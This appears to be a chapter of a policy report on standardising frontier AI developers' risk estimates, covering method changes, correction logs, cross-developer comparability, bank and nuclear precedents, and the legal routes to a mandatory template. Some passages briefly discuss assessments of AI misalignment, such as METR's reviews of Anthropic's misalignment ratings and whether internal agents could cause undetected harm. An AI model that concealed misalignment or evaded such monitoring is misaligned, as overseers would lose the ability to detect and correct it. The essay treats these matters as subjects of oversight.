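Each updated report needs a date, a version number for the report itself, and a changelog that describes how and why the report changed. A company could comply by writing "we improved our estimation method" in the changelog, without showing how much the new method changed the estimate.

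### A lower figure for a more dangerous model

Suppose a developer put the yearly risk of some harm at 0.40% for its old model. It then adopts a new estimation method and reports 0.30% for its new model. The harm, the period and the assumed safeguards are the same, so the risk appears to have fallen by a quarter. But the developer has also applied the new method to the old model:

| | Old method | New method |
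|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.40% | 0.15% |
| New model | Not estimated | 0.30% |

The change in the headline figure has two parts, in percentage points:

0.30 − 0.40 = (0.15 − 0.40) + (0.30 − 0.15) = −0.25 + 0.15 = −0.10

The new method lowered the risk estimate by 0.25 points, and the new model raised it by 0.15. The new model carries twice the risk of the old one according to the new method, which the developer now trusts.

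If a developer reports 0.40% for its old model and 0.30% for its new one, but changed its estimation method in between, readers can't tell how much of the fall is real. If the old model would have scored 0.35% under the new method, for example, the real fall is only 0.05 percentage points. A template should therefore require any developer that changes its method to re-estimate the previous model using the new method, and to publish that figure next to the new model's.

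The developer could instead run the new model through the old method, but the model effect might be different. If the old method always gives figures 2⅔ times as high as the new method, as it did for the old model, the new model would score 0.80%. The model effect would then be 0.40 percentage points instead of 0.15, although the risk would have doubled either way. Reports should therefore give the ratio as well as the difference.

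Measure 7.6 would probably not require the developer to re-estimate the old model's risk. A better method can trigger an update only if it undermines the case for accepting the risk, and here the new method makes the old model look safer.

### What happened when METR changed its method

METR has re-estimated older models in this way for a measure of ability called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model should complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a new method with 228 tasks instead of 170 and different software for running them. Two of the 14 models that METR re-estimated show how much the method mattered:

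| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-5 as a multiple of GPT-4 | 16 | 59 |

Comparing the old figure for GPT-4 with the new one for GPT-5 gives a ratio of 25, which neither method supports. The estimates are also uncertain, with a range for GPT-5 of 117 to 480 minutes under the new method.

METR tried to separate the effect of its new tasks from that of the new software that runs them. For OpenAI's o3, the new software lowered the estimate from 94 to 78 minutes on the old tasks but raised it from 116 to 119 minutes on the new ones. Some of this could be chance, but it shows that a developer who changes two parts of its method at once may not be able to attribute a fixed share of the effect to each. Even a change in the software should count as a new version of the method.

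Comparisons within one method can remain valid even when errors distort the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR's analysis treats the human completion times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

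Risk estimates could behave similarly. If a developer assumes twice as many attackers as there are, its estimates for two models may both double, but the ratio between them will still be correct. An error that grows with a model's ability would distort the ratio too. When METR introduced new tasks, its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because its horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones.

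Developers can't keep using one method indefinitely, because models become too capable for its tests to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated web page, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it uses. By November 2026, METR was describing capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

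### Restated accounts

When a company that follows international standards changes an accounting policy, it generally restates the previous year's figures as if the new policy had always applied. Suppose last year's profit was $40 million under the old policy and $15 million under the new one, and this year's is $30 million under the new one. Investors see $30 million next to $15 million, with a note about the change, and know that profit has doubled.

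The same standards treat estimates differently. A company that adopts a new technique for valuing an asset with no market price normally applies it only to later figures. A risk estimate is more like that asset's value than like an accounting policy, so an AI template would have to be stricter than accounting rules. Otherwise a developer could change its technique before each release and never publish two figures that readers can compare.

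### Correcting a figure without erasing it

Developers will also make mistakes. In March 2026, METR fixed an error in the statistical model it uses to estimate time horizons. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix lowered recent models' results by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. An error in a method can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as individual estimates, so a developer that finds one should correct every estimate it affected.

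Each correction should add a new record that points to the one it replaces, much as drug companies' electronic submissions link a new file to the old one. An invented log for the two models above might look like this:

| Record | Model | Method | Estimate | Replaces | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 1.0 | 0.40% | None | First estimate |
| 2 | Old | 2.0 | 0.15% | 1 | New method |
| 3 | New | 2.0 | 0.30% | None | First estimate |
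| 4 | Old | 2.1 | 0.16% | 2 | Error corrected |
| 5 | New | 2.1 | 0.36% | 3 | Error corrected |

Software can show records 4 and 5 by default and keep the others for anyone who needs them. The reasons should come from a code list, which would also need an entry for new evidence about an unchanged model.

If the developer overwrote record 3 with 0.36%, an official who had relied on the original 0.30% estimate when deciding not to investigate the new model could no longer show the basis for that decision. The regulator would also lose the developer's track record. If a company's first estimates repeatedly turn out too low, officials can treat its next estimate with more caution, but only if they can still see the earlier figures.

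METR publishes its old and new time horizons side by side, with a dated log of additions and corrections. But an FAQ answer on the same page gives GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours and 17 minutes, which matches the old method's figure. The new method's estimate was more than three and a half hours when METR introduced that method. The sentence doesn't name a method, so a reader can't tell that the figure is out of date. Each number in a report's prose should therefore carry the identifier of the record it comes from, so that software can flag the number when a newer record replaces that one.

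### When nobody can run the old model

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured with the old method. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. For the three oldest models, METR used the old estimates in its long-term trend and marked them on the chart.

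A developer has the weights of its own models, so it is better placed than METR. It could run the new method on a model before retiring it, and archive the weights with the prompt, tools and filters. Under Measure 10.1 of the EU code, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release, but the measure doesn't mention keeping a working copy of the model.

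Some changes of method don't require access to the model. If a developer has kept the model's answers, it can grade them again under new rules. An expert panel can also reconsider the old evidence under new assumptions about attackers. New tests do require access, because the saved answers don't cover the new questions.

The developer could then try to convert the old figure using a third model measured under both methods, but METR's data show that the result can be badly wrong. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% under the new method. Applying the same rise to GPT-4 1106 turns its 8.5 minutes into about 13, but METR measured 3.6. GPT-4 0314, an earlier version, is a closer match. Its horizon fell by 35%, which gives 5.5 minutes for version 1106, still about 50% above the measured figure.

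A converted figure should have its own code, a wide range and the name of the model used for the conversion. If no similar model exists, the developer should leave the figure blank and explain why. Charts of the developer's risk over time should then show a break at that point.

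## Would a shared format make risk estimates comparable?

Two developers could fill in every field of a risk record correctly, agree on the harm, period, baseline and safeguards, and still report estimates that aren't comparable. Suppose both report a 0.2% chance that their model contributes to a billion-dollar cyberattack within twelve months, but one assumes that 50 groups worldwide would attempt such an attack and the other assumes 500. Under the first developer's assumption, the second developer's estimate would be about 0.02%.

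A template could even make things worse, because readers who would recognize "we judge the risk to be low" as an opinion may mistake 0.002 in a database for a measurement. Officials can sort that number, average it and plot it next to figures that rest on much better evidence. There is little evidence that XBRL made the amounts in company accounts more comparable, even though accounts follow measurement rules that AI risk estimates lack.

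How much judgement can vary inside identical fields is something that can be measured, and bank supervisors have done it.

### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

Banks' estimates of loan risk are among the most standardised in format of any risk estimates. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Riskier loans require more capital, and many large banks estimate the risk with their own models. For each borrower, the bank estimates the probability of default and the share of the loan it would lose in a default. A regulatory formula converts these estimates into "risk-weighted assets", and the bank's capital divided by its total risk-weighted assets is its capital ratio.

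The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compares how 32 major banks assessed the risk of the same governments, banks and companies. The committee sets international standards for bank supervision. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed about how risky they were. For some outlier banks, the differences were large enough to move a capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction.

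A bank with €10 billion of capital and, on typical estimates, €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 10%. With the same loans and capital, it would report 12% using the most optimistic models, which implies €83 billion of risk-weighted assets, and 8% using the most pessimistic, which implies €125 billion. Most banks fell within a narrower range than this.

The spread was smallest for companies and largest for governments. The Basel Committee suggests that a shortage of defaults may be one reason. For example, a bank that has tracked 50 governments for ten years without a default has 500 government-years of data. If defaults were independent, a yearly default probability of 0.6% would still produce no defaults in that much data about 5% of the time. So if one bank entered 0.02% and another 0.5%, this record would not rule out either estimate.

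AI catastrophes are more like defaults by governments than defaults by companies, except that banks have at least some defaults to study. AI developers' risk estimates are therefore unlikely to agree more closely than the banks' did.

But the study also offers some support for a template. The committee also examined data from more than 100 banks and found that most of the variation in their average risk weights came from real differences in what the banks owned. The reported figures were noisy, but they carried information about risk. Supervisors could measure the noise only because every bank estimated the same two quantities under the same definitions. If the banks had described their borrowers as "sound" or "somewhat exposed", nobody could have calculated that differences in judgement accounted for up to two points of capital.

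If the agreement on rankings carried over to AI, and a developer said its new model was riskier than its old one, a regulator could trust that comparison more than the probability given for either model.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Nuclear engineers have tried to find out why analysts disagree. In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, in Italy, had teams from several countries analyse the auxiliary feedwater system of the French Paluel plant, which supplies water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails. The teams first built their own fault trees and later calculated from a shared one. This let the organisers separate disagreements about how the system might fail from disagreements about how often each part fails. The choice of model was a major source of the spread in their results.

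A common file format alone may not make risk estimates comparable, because two teams can use the same format even when one team's tree has a branch that the other's lacks. A pump system has a limited number of parts, and engineers know what they are. AI developers have far more freedom in choosing which routes to catastrophe to include, so that choice is likely to matter more for AI than it did at Paluel.

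Reporters may fill in the same schema differently even when they are describing things they have already done, as online platforms show. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms send the Commission a record each time they remove or restrict a user's content. The record has code lists for the type of restriction, the grounds and the category of violation, and it states whether software made the decision. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) analysed 353 million of these records, which the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports.

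They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with X's the most inconsistent, and that the platforms had only partly followed the database's structure. They partly blamed the schema, which did not fully suit what the platforms had to report. Overlapping codes can cause such inconsistency. For example, the original list had one code for scams and another for content outside the scope of the platform's service, and a platform that removed an advertisement for a fake shop could use either. Two platforms that removed the same number of scams could therefore report very different scam totals.

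The Commission adopted harmonised templates for the platforms' periodic transparency reports in November 2024. Platforms had to collect data in line with them from July 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026. The Commission also revised the database's categories to match. By then the database had been running for almost two years, so anyone who wants a continuous series has to work out how the old categories relate to the new ones.

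Eight companies with large compliance departments could not record content removals consistently, even though a platform can count removals. Probabilities are harder to record consistently, so a published code list alone will not get a handful of AI developers to do it. The researchers could detect the inconsistency because the platforms had described the same decisions in two places. An AI regulator could create a similar overlap, for example by asking for the number of near misses both in incident reports and as evidence for the risk estimate.

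### Cases that every developer would estimate

The most direct remedy is to adopt an approach used in banking. A regulator could describe an invented AI model, including its test results, safeguards and users, and ask every developer to estimate its risk using their usual method. Because all the developers would be assessing the same model, any differences between their answers would come from how they estimate risk.

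The answers would also help to interpret the developers' estimates for their own models. Suppose two of them report these figures for the same harm and period:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Own model | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Own model as a multiple of the reference case | 2 | 1 |

According to the middle row, B's model is twice as dangerous as A's. But B thinks its model is about as dangerous as the reference case, while A thinks its own is twice as dangerous as the reference case. If A simply estimates the same risk at a quarter of what B would, then A's model is the riskier one.

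One reference case can't show whether developer A is consistently optimistic. Suppose both developers estimate 1% for a second, more capable reference model. A's optimism then doesn't extend to every model, and dividing by the first-case estimates would be misleading. A regulator would need several cases that cover the range of models on the market, and it should expect that simple corrections won't fix some developers' estimates.

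The regulator could also run the exercise in stages, as the Ispra researchers did. Here are invented results for three developers:

| Stage | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dossier, own scenarios | 0.05% | 0.4% | 2% | 40 |
| Same scenarios, own probabilities | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 4 |
| Same scenarios and same number of attackers | 0.2% | 0.25% | 0.3% | 1.5 |

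In this example, most of the disagreement is about which scenarios to include, and much of the rest is about the number of attackers. Hardly any comes from how the developers interpret the test results. A regulator would therefore do better to publish a list of scenarios than to standardise the tests further.

Reference cases, however, do not test how thoroughly a developer investigates its own model, because the dossier gives every developer the same evidence. A developer that tests its models superficially could estimate the reference case perfectly and still underestimate its own risk. It could also assign its best staff to the regulator's exercise and leave the estimate for its own model to whoever is available.

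Repeated comparison could also make estimates less accurate, even as they become more comparable. European supervisors, coordinated by the European Banking Authority, regularly have banks run their models on common portfolios, then investigate the outliers. A bank with an outlying estimate therefore has a reason to move it towards the others, whether or not they are right. Similarly, if four AI developers put a reference case at 0.1% and a fifth puts it at 3%, the fifth may lower its figure to avoid an argument.

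Banking regulators eventually decided that benchmarking was not enough. In 2017 they agreed that the risk-weighted assets a bank calculates with its own models can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard method gives. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. AI has no standard method on which to base such a floor. A regulator could get part of the benefit by publishing assumptions, such as the number of attackers and their skill, and requiring developers to provide a second estimate based on them. These second estimates would be easier to compare than the developers' own, but they would all share any mistake in the regulator's assumptions, so developers should keep reporting their own best estimates as well.

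### Asking every company the same questions

Developers can give comparable answers without estimating a probability. METR has proposed a common approach to loss-of-control risks, with three groups of questions about what happens inside AI companies. The first group covers alignment, specifically what a developer's internal incidents reveal and whether training may have suppressed signs of something worse. The second covers whether the company's AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and the third covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress.

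METR has also tried having one assessor examine several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single pilot exercise. When one team makes all the judgements, a difference between two companies' results is less likely to come from the assessor's temperament, but it may still come from what each company let the team see. If the team is wrong about how AI agents behave, the error affects all four assessments, and comparing them won't reveal it.

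In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories of the EU code meet the AI Office, discussed having providers answer the same risk-forecast questions about twice a year. The answers would be pooled and anonymised.

If the questions are about the world rather than each company's own products, the exercise works like a reference case, except that nobody has to invent the case. Suppose five companies were asked for the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack causes over $1 billion of damage somewhere within a year, and they answered 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 20%. Because they are all forecasting the same event, the fortyfold spread comes entirely from differences in judgement and information. A reader who knew about this spread would treat the same companies' published risk estimates with more caution.

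How much of this information the AI Office gets depends on how the answers are pooled. The median of the five answers is 1% and the mean is 4.9%, and it couldn't tell from either figure that one company is far more worried than the rest. It could tell from a full list of anonymous answers, but it still wouldn't know which company to ask. That would be a serious loss, because the company may have seen something worrying in its own models.

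Pooling also prevents comparisons between companies, which a template is supposed to allow. But it encourages candour, since a developer that put its name to an estimate of 20% might soon find that estimate cited in a lawsuit. As a compromise, the AI Office could keep the names confidential and publish only the pooled results. Alternatively, each company could have a permanent code number, so that outsiders could follow its forecasts from round to round. With so few frontier developers, though, people in the industry could probably guess which company was which.

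The AI Office has given no public sign that it has decided to go ahead. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, an account of the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, covers the monitoring of models after release, copyright and "marginal-risk" clauses, but mentions no forecasting exercise. The clauses concern companies that are considering pushing ahead because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A company that relies on such a clause has to judge how dangerous its rival's model is, and pooled answers would not help it do so.

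### What later events can settle

Forecasts can eventually be scored against what happened, which works well for fairly common events. Suppose one company gives each of 20 independent events a 10% chance, another gives each a 30% chance, and six of the events happen. That outcome is about 22 times as likely if the second company is right, so the regulator learns quite a lot about which company to believe.

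Scoring risk estimates against outcomes is nearly useless for catastrophes, because a few years without one are almost as likely at a yearly risk of 1% as at 0.01%. Pooling results from several models helps little, because there are few frontier models and similar ones would probably fail for similar reasons.

A regulator could instead score a developer's forecasts of lesser events that could lead to a catastrophe, such as whether outsiders will bypass a particular safeguard within six months, or whether an AI-assisted attack will cost someone more than $10 million. The results would show whether the developer is consistently overconfident about its safeguards. They would be weaker evidence of how well it estimates the last steps to a catastrophe, which nobody has observed. Good scores on the lesser events seem like a reason to take the developer's estimate of catastrophic risk seriously,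 but not to treat that estimate as tested.

### The same rating for different reasons

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show that two assessors can agree on the entry in a template field but disagree about most of the basis for it.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment rating that Anthropic had raised to "low" in August. Their best guess was that the rating was right. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

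Both judgements would be recorded as "low", but they have different implications for the next model. If that model is more capable, the main support for METR's "low" weakens, while someone who trusted the alignment training might see little reason to change the rating. An official who compared only the recorded ratings would miss this difference until the ratings diverged.

A template could capture some of what a risk estimate depends on by including a field for a second estimate, which assumes that the most important supporting claim is false. Suppose two assessors both put a risk at 0.5%. If the model turned out to be more capable than the tests suggest, one would raise the figure to 0.6% and the other to 5%. The extra field shows that the second assessor relies heavily on the capability tests. Ten such fields would show more, but no fixed list would cover every claim that a long argument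 depends on.

Other evidence can't go into a public field. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public report could have reasoned soundly and still reached a more favourable view of the safeguards.

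The gap was wider in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that its general policy is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish reasoned conclusions, because some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

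The reason code "withheld for security" would record that something is missing, but Anthropic's stated reason here was commercial, so the code list would need another entry. METR's table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss is more useful, and a template could include a similar one. Even full access would not have settled everything, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

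Yes/no fields have the same weakness. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold" for automated research. METR had extensive access to the company's data and still would go no further than "plausible", so a field for whether a model has crossed the threshold would need at least a third option.

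### What prose can hold and what it hides

All this might suggest that developers should stick to written argument, which, unlike a bare probability, lets a reader dispute one claim and see which conclusions depend on it. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026, for example, the case on misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, some with several sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations and a review of the assessment. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, write the review.

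The claims also show what prose leaves unspecified. The third claim is that severe misalignment that broadly affects a model's behaviour and is unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Four considerations support it. The alignment assessment and experience with earlier models each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experience with deliberately corrupted training and an examination of how the company trained these particular models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

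Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%. (Anthropic may have meant something else.) If the four considerations are independent, and a reader starts from even odds, they combine like this:

1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/36

Odds of 1 to 36 are a probability of about 2.7%, which most people would call very unlikely. But if all four considerations rest on the same underlying evidence, they may add little to one another, and the probability stays near 20%. The chapter's wording is compatible with both estimates, so two people who disagreed by a factor of seven could both accept it.

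Even the labels can be hard to determine from prose. A commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the rating for automated research had stayed at "low" since February, with less conviction behind it because the models had outgrown the company's best tests. But METR gives the February report's conclusion as "very low". Readers should not have to search documents of up to 186 pages to find out whether a rating has changed. If each rating had a code and a date, they could have compared the two directly. A version number would also have shown that Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research between the two reports.

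METR found a smaller error in the February report. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative when it summarised a survey of how its staff used the model. METR already thought the survey was too small to show much. A typed data file with a separate code for "no answer" would make such a miscount harder, because software would produce the right count from it.

Assessors therefore disagree in both formats, but a template makes some of the disagreement visible. If one company enters 0.1% and another enters 2%, an official can ask why the estimates differ, but would have no reason to ask if both had written "low".

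### Numbers under pressure

When a risk estimate has consequences, developers also have a reason to lower the number without making the system safer. Suppose a regulator opens an investigation whenever a central estimate exceeds 1%, and a developer's three assessors put the risk at 0.6%, 0.9% and 1.8%. The mean is 1.1% and the median is 0.9%, so the developer can avoid an investigation by reporting the median, without writing anything false. Banks have a similar incentive because a lower estimate of risk usually lets them hold less capital, although the Basel Committee's benchmark doesn't show how much of the spread came from that.

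Rules can limit this. The regulator could ask for each assessor's figure, and could require a developer that switches from mean to median to report both for its previous model. It could also avoid attaching automatic consequences to the central estimate, and instead decide what to investigate by considering the range, the evidence and the reference cases together. This approach takes more staff time and loses the predictability that makes fixed thresholds attractive.

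Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A developer could decide to release a model and then hire someone to fill in the template with figures that pass every validation rule. The record would look like one from a company that had spent months on its estimate. Filing a protocol before testing would help, as it does in drug trials. Asking developers to estimate reference cases at unpredictable times would also help, because a company that rarely makes real estimates would struggle to produce consistent ones on short notice.

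Software can partly prevent false precision. Suppose one record gives 0.2% with a range from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another gives 0.2% with a range from 0.001% to 10%. A chart of central estimates would show the two models as equally risky, even though the second developer is far less certain. The regulator's software could display and export central estimates only with their ranges and methods, and could block users from averaging estimates made by different methods. These restrictions would not stop journalists from quoting the 0.2% without its range.

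## Who would receive, check and enforce the reports, and at what cost?

A regulator that asks why one developer's estimate is twenty times another's needs staff who can judge the answer and the power to insist on one. It would have to check reports at three levels:

| Level | A fault it would catch | Who does the work | Power the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | An estimate with no time period | Software | To refuse a faulty filing |
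| Consistency | "All safeguards active", although an incident report from the same month describes a broken filter | A few analysts | To combine filings and demand explanations |
| Substance | Tests that missed what the model can do | Specialists who can run the model | To see the model, internal records and staff |

Checking that a report follows the required format is cheap once somebody has written the rules, but the checks work only if reports that fail them can be refused, as the FDA found with drug submissions.

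Checking filings for consistency requires having them all in one place. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports and summaries of the risk from developers' internal use of their models, but developers publish their reports on new models on their own websites. Cal OES would have to collect those reports before it could compare them with the filings it receives.

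Expert audit takes far more labour. Suppose five developers each release four models a year and estimate six harms for each model, which makes 120 estimates a year. If two specialists need three weeks to audit each estimate, the regulator needs 720 person-weeks a year, or about 16 full-time staff. Four people could audit a random quarter of the estimates, and developers would not know in advance which ones.

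The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the requirements of a proposed federal framework would bind only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing. CAISI would have to keep pace with every frontier release.

Opinions differ on who should employ the auditors. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI governance group Fathom, favors a competitive market of independent verifiers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says no such market exists yet, so government has to supply the audits first and could gradually hand them over. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with roughly five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent. That seems right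 for now, because an auditor with two clients in a market of five would depend heavily on keeping both.

### What the three offices can do

The AI Office has the strongest powers. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission can investigate them. It can demand access to a model's weights and source code, and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the Commission's tests, so that the company can't learn the tests from the logs. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

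The Commission can appoint outside experts too. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Because the field is so small, this could count against many of the people who know the systems best.

The Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the office's secure portal, which developers and members of the public can use to report incidents. SB 53 doesn't give the office the power to test models. The state's attorney general enforces the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the act's $500 million threshold.

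*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works at Cal OES. New York's office starts with less experience but has more control over paperwork, because it can prescribe the form of developers' disclosure statements.

None of the three levels detects an incident that was never reported. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives the example of a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI did not report it to the AI Office. The institute suggests this may be partly because the law is unclear about which incidents must be reported. A regulator therefore also needs someone to look for incidents in the news and in security researchers'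 findings, then compare them with the reports it has received.

### EU SEND is a channel for documents

Model providers must send their filings to the AI Office through the EU SEND platform. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists what they should submit there: notifications of models with systemic risk, requests for reassessment, incident reports, safety frameworks and Model Reports, and explanations from companies that have not signed the code. The Commission describes all of these as documents and lists no structured data. The platform protects the confidentiality and authenticity of a Model Report, but an official who wants to compare two estimates still has to find them in the text.

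The 2026 regulation comes a little closer to a rule on format. Companies must send information digitally, and the Commission can treat a file as not received if it is "inoperable or unusable", though the sender then gets a chance to fix it. But the regulation covers evaluations and proceedings that could lead to fines, not routine Model Reports. Its technical specifications can cover how files are sent and signed, which is much less than a schema for their contents. The Commission does define the method when a provider shares information in near real time through a software interface.

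The regulation is much more exact about a company's written defence against the Commission's preliminary findings. The defence must be no longer than 50 pages, with at least 12-point type and margins of at least 2.5 centimetres, and software must be able to recognise the characters. The Commission can evidently prescribe a format when it has the legal basis and wants to.

### Legal routes to a mandatory template

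| Route | Who decides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Revised EU code | The AI Office and the companies that sign | Companies can decline to sign |
| Commission delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Reaches the technical documentation, not the Model Report |
| Commission implementing act | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Needs a specific power in the AI Act |
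| Harmonised European standard | Standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Slow, and formally voluntary |
| State rules | New York's office, or state legislatures | Each state may want its own form |
| US federal law | Congress | No bill has passed |

Revising the code is the most direct route, since the Model Report comes from the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, which puts the first review no later than mid-2027. Signatories would then be invited to sign the new text, and they may withdraw at any time. Companies have a reason to accept a template they mildly dislike, because a company that withdraws still has to comply with the AI Act, explain how it does so, and probably answer more requests for information.

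A template can bind everyone only if the act itself provides a basis for it. The act does this for summaries of training data, which must follow a template from the AI Office, as the European Commission explains in its notice on that template. It has no equivalent clause for risk estimates.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission amend, by delegated act, the list of technical documentation that providers must keep. The Commission could add a structured risk estimate to that list, but the AI Office would then have to request it from each company. The 2024 text also lets the Commission set common rules by implementing act if the code of practice proves inadequate. The Commission has accepted the code, so that power is of little use for now.

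Providers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so most would probably use its template without being required to.

In mid-2026, Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to enact such a law, and it added some requirements. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which reports this, suggests that the state laws could become a national standard in practice. Shared wording would help, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that US states and foreign governments still disagree on key definitions and on who should be covered. Such details have often held up legislation, and they would also hold up a shared template, because a form needs one definition per field.

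Three federal proposals were pending in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) shares much of its definition of catastrophic risk with California's law, including the exclusion for information already available elsewhere. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan gives the same threshold for a frontier model as California's law, 10²⁶ operations. One code list of harms could therefore serve both laws. The sponsors have since revised the Act, and Transformer reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

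Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a package, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Developers could then have to submit a completed template to get that approval, as drug makers submit applications. Schiff had called for independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). These monitors could do the third level of checking.

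The SAFE AI Act is the least settled. Its sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but their announcement mentions no reporting format (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They are still asking for comments on the text, so they could easily add a format.

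A law could make a template mandatory with a single clause requiring developers to report "in the form that the regulator prescribes". If the law required only "transparency" or "a summary", a developer could keep its own headings and argue that it had complied.

### Using securities law instead

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a brief for the Social Science Research Council, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that listed US companies report AI risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Since 2023, the Commission has required these companies to report important cybersecurity incidents within four business days of judging them important, and to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks. Strauss and colleagues want the same rules for AI, with machine-readable tags on the main elements so that analysts can compare companies and spot patterns over time.

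One study examined 7,856 filings about AI that companies had made between regular reports. A language model classified two-thirds of those with enough text as positive, and safety rarely came up. Most disclosures of AI's effects appeared under a voluntary catch-all heading, which suggests that companies don't know where to report those effects.

The proposal has practical advantages. The SEC already receives and validates tagged data, and companies already fear misleading their investors. But it covers only companies that report publicly, and in October 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Strauss and colleagues therefore also want to make it harder for large companies to stay private.

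A bigger difficulty is that disclosure under securities law depends on what matters to an investor. Courts weigh the probability of an event and the size of its effect on the company. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.1% yearly chance that its model contributes to a $1 billion cyberattack. Even if it had to pay for all the damage, its expected loss would be $1 million a year. Investors in a company worth hundreds of billions could ignore that loss, but a public-safety regulator could not ignore the risk of the attack. The tags would suit incidents and the company's oversight arrangements better than estimates of catastrophic risk.

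### Which fields to keep confidential

Developers have two main objections to detailed reporting. A list of how often each safeguard fails would show attackers which one to attack first. Details of tests and training could show competitors what works.

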